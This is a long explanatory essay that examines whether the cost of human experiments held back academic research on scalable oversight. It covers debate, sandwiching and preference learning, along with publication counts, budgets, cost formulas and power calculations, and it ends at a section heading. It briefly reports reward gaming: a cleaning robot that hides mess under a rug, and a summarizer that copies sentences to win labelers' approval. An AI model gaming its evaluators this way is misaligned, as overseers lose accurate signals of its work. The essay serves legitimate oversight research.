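# Did the Cost of Human Experiments Hold Back Academic Research on Scalable Oversight?

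## Scalable oversight in 2016 and the claim that it cost too much to study

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check, or has time to check only rarely. The problem arises because training an AI system usually requires a signal of how well the system did. In chess, a computer can produce that signal from the rules, which determine who won. For medical advice or a long piece of software, a person has to judge the work and may lack the time or knowledge to do it well. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent unintended behavior in AI systems, have recognized this problem since at least 2016.

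Universities published little on scalable oversight in the first years after 2016. One explanation is that experiments cost too much, since they seem to require paying labelers, judges, debaters and experts. This explanation assumes that academic research stalled, which is only partly true. It is also easy to confuse with a different point about cost that is part of the problem's definition.

### The cleaning robot and its oversight budget

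*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contains the best-known early statement of the problem. The paper lists five research problems that its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, considered ready for experiments. It uses "scalable supervision" and "scalable oversight" interchangeably. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones, which probably belong to someone. People in the office could tell the robot whether they have lost anything, but they wouldn't want to be asked every time it cleans the floor.

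The designers want to know how happy a user would be with the robot's work after inspecting it for a few hours. No one can spend that long on each training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can do well on visible dirt by hiding the mess under a rug, but a user who spent hours inspecting the result would be unhappy with it.

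Amodei and colleagues turn this into a technical problem with a variant of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Normally the system sees its reward throughout training. In their "semi-supervised" variant, it sees the reward for only a small fraction of N episodes, but the experimenters score it on the total reward from all N. The visible episodes may be a random sample. In the more interesting version, the system selects the episodes whose rewards it is shown, and the aim is to keep both the number of these episodes and the training time low. The baseline is to ignore the episodes without visible rewards, which makes learning very slow. A good method would learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward, by learning which readily available signals predict the real reward and when they stop predicting it.

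"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" briefly describes two other approaches. In distant supervision, people supply general facts or rough rules about the right answers instead of judging each answer. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent delegates to sub-agents and rewards them, so only the top-level agent has to learn from scarce human feedback.

Expense is part of the definition of scalable oversight because the true objective is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". But the expense of supervising a system is different from the expense of doing research on supervision. A researcher can study scarce oversight without paying anybody by taking a video game in which the computer keeps score and hiding the score most of the time. Most of the experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed were of this kind.

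The meaning of scalable oversight has changed since 2016. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, applies the term to any case where checking outputs directly is impossible or impractical. In 2016 the supervisor mainly lacked time, but under the later definitions they may also be unable to judge the work, which is harder to simulate by hiding a score. This later version of the problem is the main reason experiments need people and have to pay them.

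### Preference labels, debate, consultancy and sandwiching

A preference label records which of two outputs a person thinks is better. A system can learn from many such labels to predict what people will prefer, and a second system can then be trained to produce outputs that the first predicts people will prefer. Flaws that the labelers fail to notice carry over into the second system.

Debate is meant to help people judge AI systems that know more than they do. As Irving and Askell describe it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a debater who lies will lose, because an honest opponent can point the judge to a flaw small enough to check.

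Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer. If judges do no better with two debaters than with one adviser, the second debater has not helped them.

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For medical advice, these groups could be laypeople and doctors. The less capable group supervises the model, using whatever tools the researchers can devise, and the experiment succeeds if that group's judgments come to match the experts'.

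### A slow start

"Stalled" could refer to papers about learning from human feedback, experiments with human participants, or experiments on tasks beyond the judge's ability, and these three have very different histories.

Researchers never stopped publishing papers on learning from feedback. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped the scientific literature by citation links and identified eight clusters that dealt with safety, containing 15,197 papers in total. Of these, 6,154 were on robustness (largely the study of inputs designed to fool a model), 5,004 were on interpretability (the attempt to understand what happens inside a model), and 4,039 were on reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving it as a formula.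 Reward learning research grew substantially in the second half of the 2010s, though less sharply than the other two areas and from a higher starting point.

Reward learning, however, is related to scalable oversight but distinct from it. All three of its clusters belong to the study of human-robot interaction, and their most-cited papers date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Toner and Acharya thought that much of this work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Their estimates of how much of it is relevant to safety are also inconsistent. For the cluster that includes learning from human feedback, the main text gives 81 percent and the appendix gives 56 percent.

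Their search terms included "scalable supervision," but none of the eight clusters is about it. The method could easily miss a small literature, because a cluster qualified only if at least 5 percent of its papers contained one of the keywords. A few dozen oversight papers scattered among thousands on reinforcement learning would not have shown up. But the method was unlikely to miss a large, self-contained academic literature, so it is fair to conclude that none existed when they drew up their map in 2021.

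*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, published in 2026, used a language model to sort by title and abstract all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classed 2,328 as safety papers, including 164 on scalable oversight, 657 on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness. From 2019 to 2022, the three conferences together accepted only 114 safety papers. If scalable oversight had the same 7 percent share then as over the whole period, that comes to about eight papers in four years. This is a rough guess, since the mix of topics changed, and conference counts leave out the preprints, workshop papers and blog posts where much safety work appears. Still, the whole field was tiny by this measure, and the price of human judges cannot explain why so few people were working on AI safety of any kind, including the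 branches that need only computers.

Steep growth came later. *A genealogy of AI safety*, also from 2026, made two keyword counts of arXiv preprints, one for safety as a whole and one for learning from human feedback.

| Year | Safety papers at the three conferences | Safety papers on arXiv | arXiv papers on learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 351 | 25 |
| 2022 | 48 | 427 | 43 |
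| 2023 | 101 | 890 | 275 |
| 2024 | 370 | 2,191 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 744 | 3,813 | 1,777 |

The figure in the last column rose about seventyfold in four years, but the keywords are broad. They include "reward models" and "preference optimization", which had by then become part of the standard way to finish training a commercial language model (a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it). Many of these papers have little to do with supervisors who can't reliably judge the work they oversee.

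None of these counts separates out human-feedback experiments, meaning studies whose results depend on judgments that researchers collect from people during the study. A paper that proposes a new training formula and tests it on preference labels collected years earlier is counted even if it recruited no participants. Human-feedback experiments do still appear. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two, one that gave people opposing arguments and one that gave them research guidance from a model. Neither approach had an overall advantage over simply consulting the model. But a few examples don't establish a trend, and the evidence remains weakest on how many human experiments are run each year.

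Almost no research existed on tasks beyond the judge's ability, so there was little that could have stalled. In 2021 Cotra knew of no paper that carried out her whole proposal. In the discussion below her essay, she considered a stricter reading, in which the model can outdo its trainers' evaluations as well as their demonstrations. She thought nobody had published anything that met it, which would include the well-funded AI companies.

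The evidence therefore points to a slow start, not a halt. The later work also leaned toward industry. Cotra wrote that this kind of research had only just become possible, mostly in industry labs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) put 39 percent of the leading companies' relevant papers under "enhancing human feedback", defined as better ways of using human preferences where people might struggle to give adequate feedback. Mechanistic interpretability came next with 24 percent. Companies had thus made this research a priority, even if academics held back from it. The category is broader than "scalable oversight" in the conference count, so the 39 percent isn't directly comparable with the 7, but the difference in labels probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

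### Who has blamed cost

Irving and Askell come closest to giving the cost explanation. They wanted people to stand in for AI debaters until the technology was good enough. One version of their plan needed experts who could argue for a wrong answer in their own field. They conceded that such debaters might be "quite difficult or expensive" to find, and in the same sentence offered three solutions. Researchers could spend more, since machine learning "is a well funded field". They could accept other kinds of expertise, such as knowledge of soccer or cricket. Or they could make the experiments interesting enough to attract volunteers.

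They mention expense in one other place, noting that people are slow and expensive compared with computers, so data from live questioning may be scarce. They also say a good experiment needs enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical significance, which involves both cost and the separate problem of missing datasets. Their main complaints, though, were that AI systems could not yet debate in natural language and that safety researchers lacked the training to run experiments on people. And they were writing in 2019 about experiments they hoped others would run, so their paper is weak evidence about why those experiments didn't happen.

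Motmans puts the claim more bluntly in *Social Scientists in the Quest for AI Alignment*, a student article from the French business school ESSEC. Motmans calls the need for domain experts one of the 2019 proposal's main constraints and describes their use as "both expensive and inefficient", but does not mention the three ways around it. Motmans adds that language models have since removed the constraint, because any social scientist can now use capable AI debaters. This is a reasonable reading of one type of experiment, but the article gives no prices and no evidence that anyone abandoned a study for lack of money. It also covers only the debaters, not the separate expense of judges and labelers, who need no special expertise.

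Others attributed the slow pace of the work to the limits of the models. Bowman and colleagues call empirical work on the problem "not straightforward" because AI systems do not yet broadly exceed human abilities. Cotra wrote that until about 2019 researchers had no access to models that could beat people at "fuzzy" tasks, those without a simple automatic score, and that safety researchers had largely settled their agendas before such models arrived. She expected the work to involve "dealing with human contractors", but listed this alongside software engineering as an ordinary part of the job. One leading paper on human feedback describes how OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Cotra guessed that if Paul Christiano had not led that work, nothing comparable might have appeared for another year or so. If she was right, the field was short of people who wanted to do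 the research.

Funders do not seem to have considered human labor unaffordable either. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed in January 2022, invited academics among others to apply for up to $1 million over two years. It asked for ways to improve human feedback where good reward signals would otherwise be "prohibitively difficult, expensive, or time-consuming" to provide. That phrase describes the expense of supervising a system, which was the problem posed in 2016, rather than the cost of studying that problem. In the accompanying *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra asked for studies with non-expert raters on expert tasks, and for measurements of how results change with the amount of human labor. However, the request came more than five years after the problem was posed, so it is not evidence of what a university group could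 raise in 2017.

*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that scalable oversight received more grant money per paper than the average safety topic. This could mean that funds were not short, or that each oversight paper cost more to produce, as the cost explanation supposes. The comparison also pools many years and does not separate grants to universities from other grants.

None of these writers makes the full claim that academic research on scalable oversight stalled because human experiments cost too much. The claim combines a 2019 worry about hiring experts, a student's later summary of that worry, and perhaps the word "expensive" in the original definition. It could still be true, and if it is, the answers to three questions should support it.

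To judge whether costs were high relative to academic budgets, we need to compare the price of a particular experiment with the size of a grant. Expert debaters could have been unaffordable while preference labels were cheap, in which case cost would explain why some experiments weren't done, but not others.

We can test this claim by checking whether academics did the work that needed no paid people. Experiments that hide a video game's rewards from the agent need only computing time, as do those with simulated labelers, programs that supply preference labels in a person's place. If academics took up this work eagerly but left the human studies alone, wages are a plausible explanation. If they neglected both, something else kept them away.

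Whether human experiments became more common once costs fell is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because the language models that made debaters cheap also made the experiments worth running. A rise in human studies after 2022 would fit the cost explanation and Cotra's account equally well. The useful cases are those where experiments became cheaper while the models stayed the same, or where the models improved but the judges still had to be people paid by the hour.

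## What a human experiment costs and what academic budgets allow

A university group that wants to test debate with human judges has to pay for more than the judging. The whole bill looks like this:

Cost = J × P × H × W × (1 + F) + screening + pilots + discarded responses + software + staff time

J is the number of judgments the experiment needs, P the number of people who take part in each one, H the hours each person spends, and W their hourly pay. F is the recruitment platform's fee, as a fraction of pay. The items after the multiplication are harder to predict, and staff time can easily exceed the participants' wages.

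### What goes into the bill

P depends mainly on who argues. If language models do the debating, the judge is the only person to pay. A debate between people takes three participants, and a consultancy takes two.

The hours required vary even more. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), online judges questioned AI debaters, and each task took about 11 minutes. Human debaters arguing about a short story have to read it first, and the stories used at New York University (NYU) take "tens of minutes to read", according to Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The NYU team saved some of that time by having two or three people read a story and then debate several questions about it.

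Rahman and colleagues offered about $16 an hour for a screening survey on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit study participants. Prolific charged a fee of $493.33 on $1,480 of pay, so F was one third. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) paid averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They adjusted the rates partly because their estimates of task length changed and partly to get people to turn up on time for group sessions.

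Screening was expensive for Rahman and colleagues because they wanted equal numbers of judges with mainstream and skeptical views about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people to find 68 judges, so screening alone cost $29 per judge. An experiment that can use any fluent English speaker would avoid most of this cost.

Some responses are unusable. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and sometimes removed responses at random to balance the groups. At that rate, a team needs about 136 recruits for every 100 usable responses.

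The software and staff time an experiment needs depend on how complicated the interaction is. Carro and colleagues ran their study on existing survey and chat-room tools, but one of the researchers had to moderate each discussion among human judges, and the team reviewed every submission by hand. The NYU researchers built their own debate platform, recruited and managed the debaters, and held regular feedback sessions.

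All of this pays for data on one version of the experiment. If the researchers change the rules of the debate, they need J new judgments, because the old ones were made under different rules. Four full-size versions cost four times the wages, although the software and some of the screening can be reused. Small pilots reduce the number of expensive reruns. In the paper from the NYU work, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used pilots to set the length limits and found that judges needed to be able to ask questions. Even so, they developed the consultancy comparison only in June 2023, four months into data collection. They kept the earlier debates instead of starting over, so each condition had a different mix of participants. They expected changes to the rules to become much faster and easier to test once AI systems could debate well.

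### How many judgments are enough

J depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Human judges in the NYU study were right 84 percent of the time after debates between people and 74 percent after consultancies. Suppose these are the true rates and another group wants to confirm the difference. By convention, it accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The usual approximation for the number of judgments in each condition is:

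n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here a and b are cut-off points on the normal distribution: 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and 0.8416 for 80 percent power. The square of their sum is 7.849. The part in square brackets measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance, and with accuracies of 0.84 and 0.74 it comes to 0.1344 + 0.1924 = 0.3268. The accuracies differ by 0.10, which is 0.01 when squared. So n = 7.849 × 0.3268 ÷ 0.01, or about 256 judgments per condition and 512 in all.

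The number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so small effects are expensive to detect. Detecting a difference between 84 and 79 percent would take about 943 judgments per condition, compared with 72 for a difference between 84 and 64 percent.

Michael and colleagues had fewer judgments than the formula recommends, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. Their result was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. Another group could have copied the design, found no significant difference, and been unable to tell whether debate had failed or the sample was too small. A cheap version of the experiment was possible, but risky for a student who needed a publishable result.

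The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. Ten judgments from one person provide less information than single judgments from ten people, because a good judge tends to be good every time. If each judge works in only one condition, the standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r is how strongly one person's judgments resemble each other. With eight judgments per person and an illustrative r of 0.05, an n of 256 becomes about 346. The NYU team drew all its judges and debaters from a pool of 19 people. Its main result remained significant, though barely, in a model that allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.0487).

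Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant a single debate, but this meant recruiting far more people. They also asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, so that the two could be compared. This can reduce the sample needed to show that judges improve, though comparing debate with consultancy still takes two groups. They calculated beforehand that they needed at least 200 people across ten groups, assuming a medium-sized effect.

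### Three designs and their prices

The table gives estimated costs for 512 judgments under three designs. The online judge's 11 minutes and $16 an hour come from Rahman and colleagues, though the $16 assumes that judging pays the same as their screening survey. The other rates and the hour per person are round-number assumptions, but Michael and colleagues did pay their judges by the hour.

| Design | People per judgment | Time each | Hourly pay | Wages for one round | Wages for four rounds |
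|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online judge, AI debaters | 1 | 11 minutes | $16 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Judge and two human debaters | 3 | 1 hour | $20 | $31,000 | $123,000 |
| Judge and two expert debaters | 3 | 1 hour | $20 for the judge, $100 for each expert | $113,000 | $451,000 |

The first row leaves out several costs. If 27 percent of responses are unusable but must still be paid for, wages rise to about $2,040. Prolific's fee raises the total to $2,730, and a screening survey like the one by Rahman and colleagues raises it to roughly $4,700. This is about three times the original figure, but still less than many research groups spend on conference travel. Model use for the AI debaters costs extra.

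The second row is a little high for a study that compares debate with consultancy. Half the sessions need only two people, which brings the total down to $25,600. On the same assumptions, the 250 human debates and consultancies in the NYU study would have cost about $13,000 in wages. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team, so the extra spending was probably lower.

Another way to reduce the cost of human debaters is to have several judges read the transcript of the same debate. With four judges for each debate, 512 judgments need 128 debates, and the wages fall from $31,000 to about $15,000. But the judgments are then less independent, and the judges can no longer ask the debaters questions, which the NYU pilots had found to be important.

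The $100 in the table is only an example, because expert pay varies too much between fields for any single rate to be reliable. A group with $100,000 for wages could run one full-size round if it paid expert debaters about $87 an hour each. So Irving and Askell had reason to worry in 2019 about the expense of experts, at least for a group that expected to revise its design several times. This worry does not apply to online judges, because their total wages stay low even over many rounds.

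### What academics had to spend

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* give a good idea of what a single student might have to spend. They offered graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The online experiment, at $4,700, would take about 6 percent of the research half. One round of debates between people would take about 41 percent, and four rounds would cost more than the entire research half.

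Paying a student to spend a year on a study like the one at NYU would cost $75,000, several times the participants' estimated wages. A year spent on simulations would cost the same in salary but might produce more papers, so human experiments could be unattractive to a student even when the participants are affordable.

Larger grants could cover most designs. The same OpenAI program offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and listed scalable oversight among its interests. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The deadline was February 18, 2024, according to Northwestern University's *OpenAI* notice.

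The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs a similar fund with partners from industry and philanthropy. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports 2025 grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with over £27 million going to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The AI Safety Fund gave 11 recipients more than $5 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, or at least $455,000 each on average. One round of expert debates would use about a quarter of a grant that size. Four rounds would use nearly all of it and leave almost nothing for the researchers' salaries.

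These averages cover only the groups that won funding. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so at most one in 13 succeeded. AISI promised another round in the summer of 2026, but later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year. Philanthropic money was also limited. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) Open Philanthropy was the field's largest philanthropic funder, and $12 million would cover about two dozen grants of $500,000 across every kind of alignment research.

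Most of these programs, like Open Philanthropy's request for proposals, came too late to explain the slow start. In 2017 a group would have needed a general research grant or a sympathetic donor. By 2023, general science grants sometimes helped pay for such work. The NYU study drew on two awards from the US National Science Foundation, as well as money from Open Philanthropy and from Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

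By 2025, at least one large funder was explicitly asking for human experiments. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, invites small trials to improve the design of such experiments. It also asks for human tests of "prover-estimator debate", a newer version of debate meant to stop a dishonest debater from winning with arguments too tangled to refute. The three winning projects that AISI chose to describe instead concern an AI system designed to be safe, the economics of incentives, and a more predictable way to train models. In a neighboring field, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Stanford researchers $500,000 for a 2024–2025 project in which people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another.

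Carro and colleagues show that researchers outside rich laboratories can do this work. Many of the team work at universities in Argentina, and they paid for five human experiments with support from a Brazilian AI governance center and a program called Kairos Pathfinder. Anthropic credits helped cover the cost of the models. Their study shows that online judging was affordable in 2026, but because AI systems could do the debating by then, it doesn't show whether the same team could have paid for human debaters.

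Funders seem to have considered computing the scarcer resource. AISI offers its grantees cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", and half of OpenAI's student award was for computing and research. Neither program identifies paying human participants as an obstacle, though both would presumably have allowed it as a research expense.

### Ethics review, recruitment and waiting

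Even with funding, university researchers normally need approval from an ethics board before they recruit anyone, and often again when they change the procedure. Rahman and colleagues obtained approval before starting, and Carro and colleagues went through the ethics committee of the University of Buenos Aires. Researchers can usually start an experiment with simulated judges, and restart it if it fails, without this step.

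Finding the right people also takes time. Rahman and colleagues started with 39,736 eligible people on Prolific, surveyed 650, shortlisted 158 and ended with 68, of whom only 51 judged debates. Online recruitment at least offers a large pool. The NYU team wanted experienced debaters, found 12 on the university's debate team, and had to work around their availability over the spring and summer. It set aside hours each week so that debaters and judges could respond to one another without long gaps. Higher pay can help with attendance, but it can't do much to increase the number of skilled debaters at one university.

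The NYU researchers ran their first pilots in the fall of 2022 and collected data from February to August 2023. They needed nearly a year to reach final results, which they attributed to the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics. Bowman called it a "fairly intensive many-month effort". With more money they could have hired a programmer or more debaters, but they would still have had to watch people use the rules to learn which ones worked.

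Grants also add delay. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of its deadline, but AISI's process was slower. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the call opened on July 30, 2025, and applicants who passed two stages could expect a decision in November. The UK government announced the first awards on February 20, 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a university has to cover participants' wages before AISI reimburses it. A group that applied when the call opened, heard back in November and then worked at the NYU team's pace would have had its results near the end of 2026.

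## Collecting preference labels, and replacing the labelers with simulations

Most of the experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed needed no paid people. They wanted to begin with two standard reinforcement learning tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging a pendulum upright, and to show the agent its reward on a random 10 percent of episodes. They expected this to work because the rewards in these tasks are simple. Atari games would come next. An agent might learn to read the score off the screen after seeing only a few true rewards, or it might request the number of points it earned in the frame where an enemy ship blew up. Researchers could make the game harder to supervise by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one. People might supply the rewards only at the last stage, on tasks such as robot locomotion, and only if the agent could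 by then learn from very few rewards.

### Modest uptake of the free experiments

Some academics took up the idea quickly. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by a group at Berkeley, appeared six months later. It defined a version in which the agent sees its reward in a few settings but has to perform well in many others where it sees none. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied an agent that incurs a fixed penalty each time it looks at its reward. Looking is worth the penalty only if the information improves later choices. Calculating the exact value of that information is intractable even when the agent only chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs, so the team compared rules of thumb.

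Schulze and Evans continued this work at Oxford in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018). Both teams used problems small enough to list every state in a table, far simpler than an Atari game. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), from DeepMind, tried a cruder approach to scarce rewards, labeling a few recorded attempts, assuming a reward of zero everywhere else, and training on both.

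Few papers studied this problem, although anyone with an ordinary computer could have started on it. That fits the rough estimate of eight oversight papers at the main conferences from 2019 to 2022. In these studies, the "cost" of looking at a reward was a number inside a simulation, so wages can't explain why so few people worked on the problem.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Researchers did soon run Atari experiments with hidden scores, but they replaced the scarce rewards with preference labels. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hid the scores of seven Atari games and the rewards of eight simulated robot tasks. People compared pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. Training had three parts, which ran at the same time:

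1. The agent acted in the game and adjusted its behavior to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The predictions came from a reward model, a neural network that estimates how good each moment is.
2. The program sent pairs of clips to a person, who marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit the answers collected so far.

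The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) ÷ [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model predicts over clips A and B. The formula uses only the gap between them. It gives a 73 percent chance that the person prefers A if A scores one point more than B, and a 95 percent chance if A scores three points more. Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If A is one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B, so unlikely answers change the model most. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the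 time, which stops the model from treating any choice as certain.

The formula implies that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they should prefer A to C by six to one. Real choices don't always follow this pattern. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare the answers of two chatbots, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that their votes violate Luce's axiom, the assumption behind the formula.

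Christiano and colleagues also found that labels collected only at the start of training weren't enough. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. As the agent's behavior changes, the reward model needs labels on the new behavior, so an old dataset can't fully replace people labeling during the experiment.

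### Five hours of labor for an Atari game

Contractors supplied most of the labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. They typically took three to five seconds per label, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an experiment on one Atari game at about $25 for a day of computing and about $36 for five hours of labor at the US minimum wage.

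If every robot task took an hour and every game took five, labeling all 15 tasks would take 43 hours. That labor would cost about $310 at the minimum wage, or $690 at the $16 an hour used in the earlier estimates. A university group could have afforded this in 2017. The researchers ran each human experiment only once, but even running each one five times would have cost only about $1,600 at the minimum wage. Time seems to have been scarcer than money, since one of the researchers labeled two of the robot tasks because the team was running short of it.

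The team also tested a simulated labeler that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated labels. But in the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the real score. People could also teach behaviors that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which the authors gave in under an hour.

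The well-funded labs also kept using simulated labelers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives "more rapid experimentation" as one reason for generating preferences from the game score.

### Sixty thousand summaries

Labels cost more when labelers have to read text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method at OpenAI to a version of the language model GPT-2. Labelers from the data company Scale AI chose the best of four texts. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, the team used up to 60,000 choices.

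The labels were poor. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among the same four texts, they agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with the labelers only 38 to 46 percent of the time (the main text and the appendix assign these figures differently). Labelers preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences, which would make this a small version of the scalable oversight problem.

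Training labels were only part of the cost. Scale AI asked extra questions to find reliable workers and threw away answers from poor ones. In a short experiment, this quality control could easily cost more than the labels the researchers used. Evaluation was also expensive. The team compared 11 pairs of summarization systems on two datasets, with 1,024 articles per comparison and three labelers per article. That required about 67,600 judgments, more than the team used to train any one model.

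Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the quality problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, paid them to complete a training course, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers. They built a labeling website, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and fired the weakest performers. Labelers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities. When choosing between two summaries, labelers came to agree with researchers 77 percent of the time, about the same as the 73 percent agreement among researchers.

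The resulting dataset had 64,832 comparisons and took "thousands of labeler hours", as well as a lot of the researchers' own time. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 5,000, each comparison took two to five minutes, and wages at $16 an hour would total $32,000 to $80,000. Training the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, one successful run would add about $23,000.

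Even OpenAI left out a comparison because of the cost of labor. A fair test would have had labelers spend as much time writing good summaries as they spent giving preference labels, then trained a model to imitate those summaries. Stiennon and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive". It is the clearest case in this early work of labor costs limiting an experiment, though the study still went ahead without the control condition.

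A university with a large grant could have paid for the labels, but it would have struggled to also pay for a large language model like the one OpenAI had trained in-house, the computing to run reinforcement learning on it, and a team to manage labelers for months. A smaller version was more realistic. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so a group that bought 8,000 labels instead of 64,000 would have lost about three points and spent only $4,000 to $10,000 on labelers' wages. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, but universities had fewer ways to do that.

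### Scripted teachers at Berkeley

Academics working on robots and games mostly turned to simulated labelers. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed *PEBBLE* to let an agent learn from fewer comparisons. The agent first explores without any goal, so that people have varied behavior to compare from the start. It also reuses old experience by recalculating the rewards each time the reward model changes. In the main tests, a scripted teacher read the true reward and preferred whichever clip scored higher. In the human trials, the authors labeled the clips themselves, which took 50 to 200 answers per behavior and at most an hour of their time. A backflip took 50 labels, compared with 900 in 2017.

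*PEBBLE* calls human feedback "very expensive", but the wages for its main tests would have been low. For each method and task, ten runs with 1,400 labels each would take about 19 hours at five seconds a label, or about $310 at $16 an hour. Lee and colleagues gave other reasons for using a script instead of people: it answers immediately, and the true reward lets them measure success exactly.

A perfect teacher makes the problem too easy, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with teachers that make several kinds of error. One chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often picks the worse clip when the two are close. Another gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. A short-sighted teacher discounts earlier moments by 10 percent per step, so a moment ten steps before the end of a clip has 35 percent of its normal weight. Others skip a pair when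 both clips are bad, or call the clips equal when their scores are close.

Two leading methods, including PEBBLE, worked fairly well with perfect labels but often did poorly when the simulated teacher made mistakes. Researchers could find this weakness with one graphics card and no participants. B-Pref describes real human input as ideal but "prohibitive" for a benchmark, because people can't evaluate candidate algorithms quickly enough. Higher wages would not have removed that delay.

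### A simulated crowd for language models

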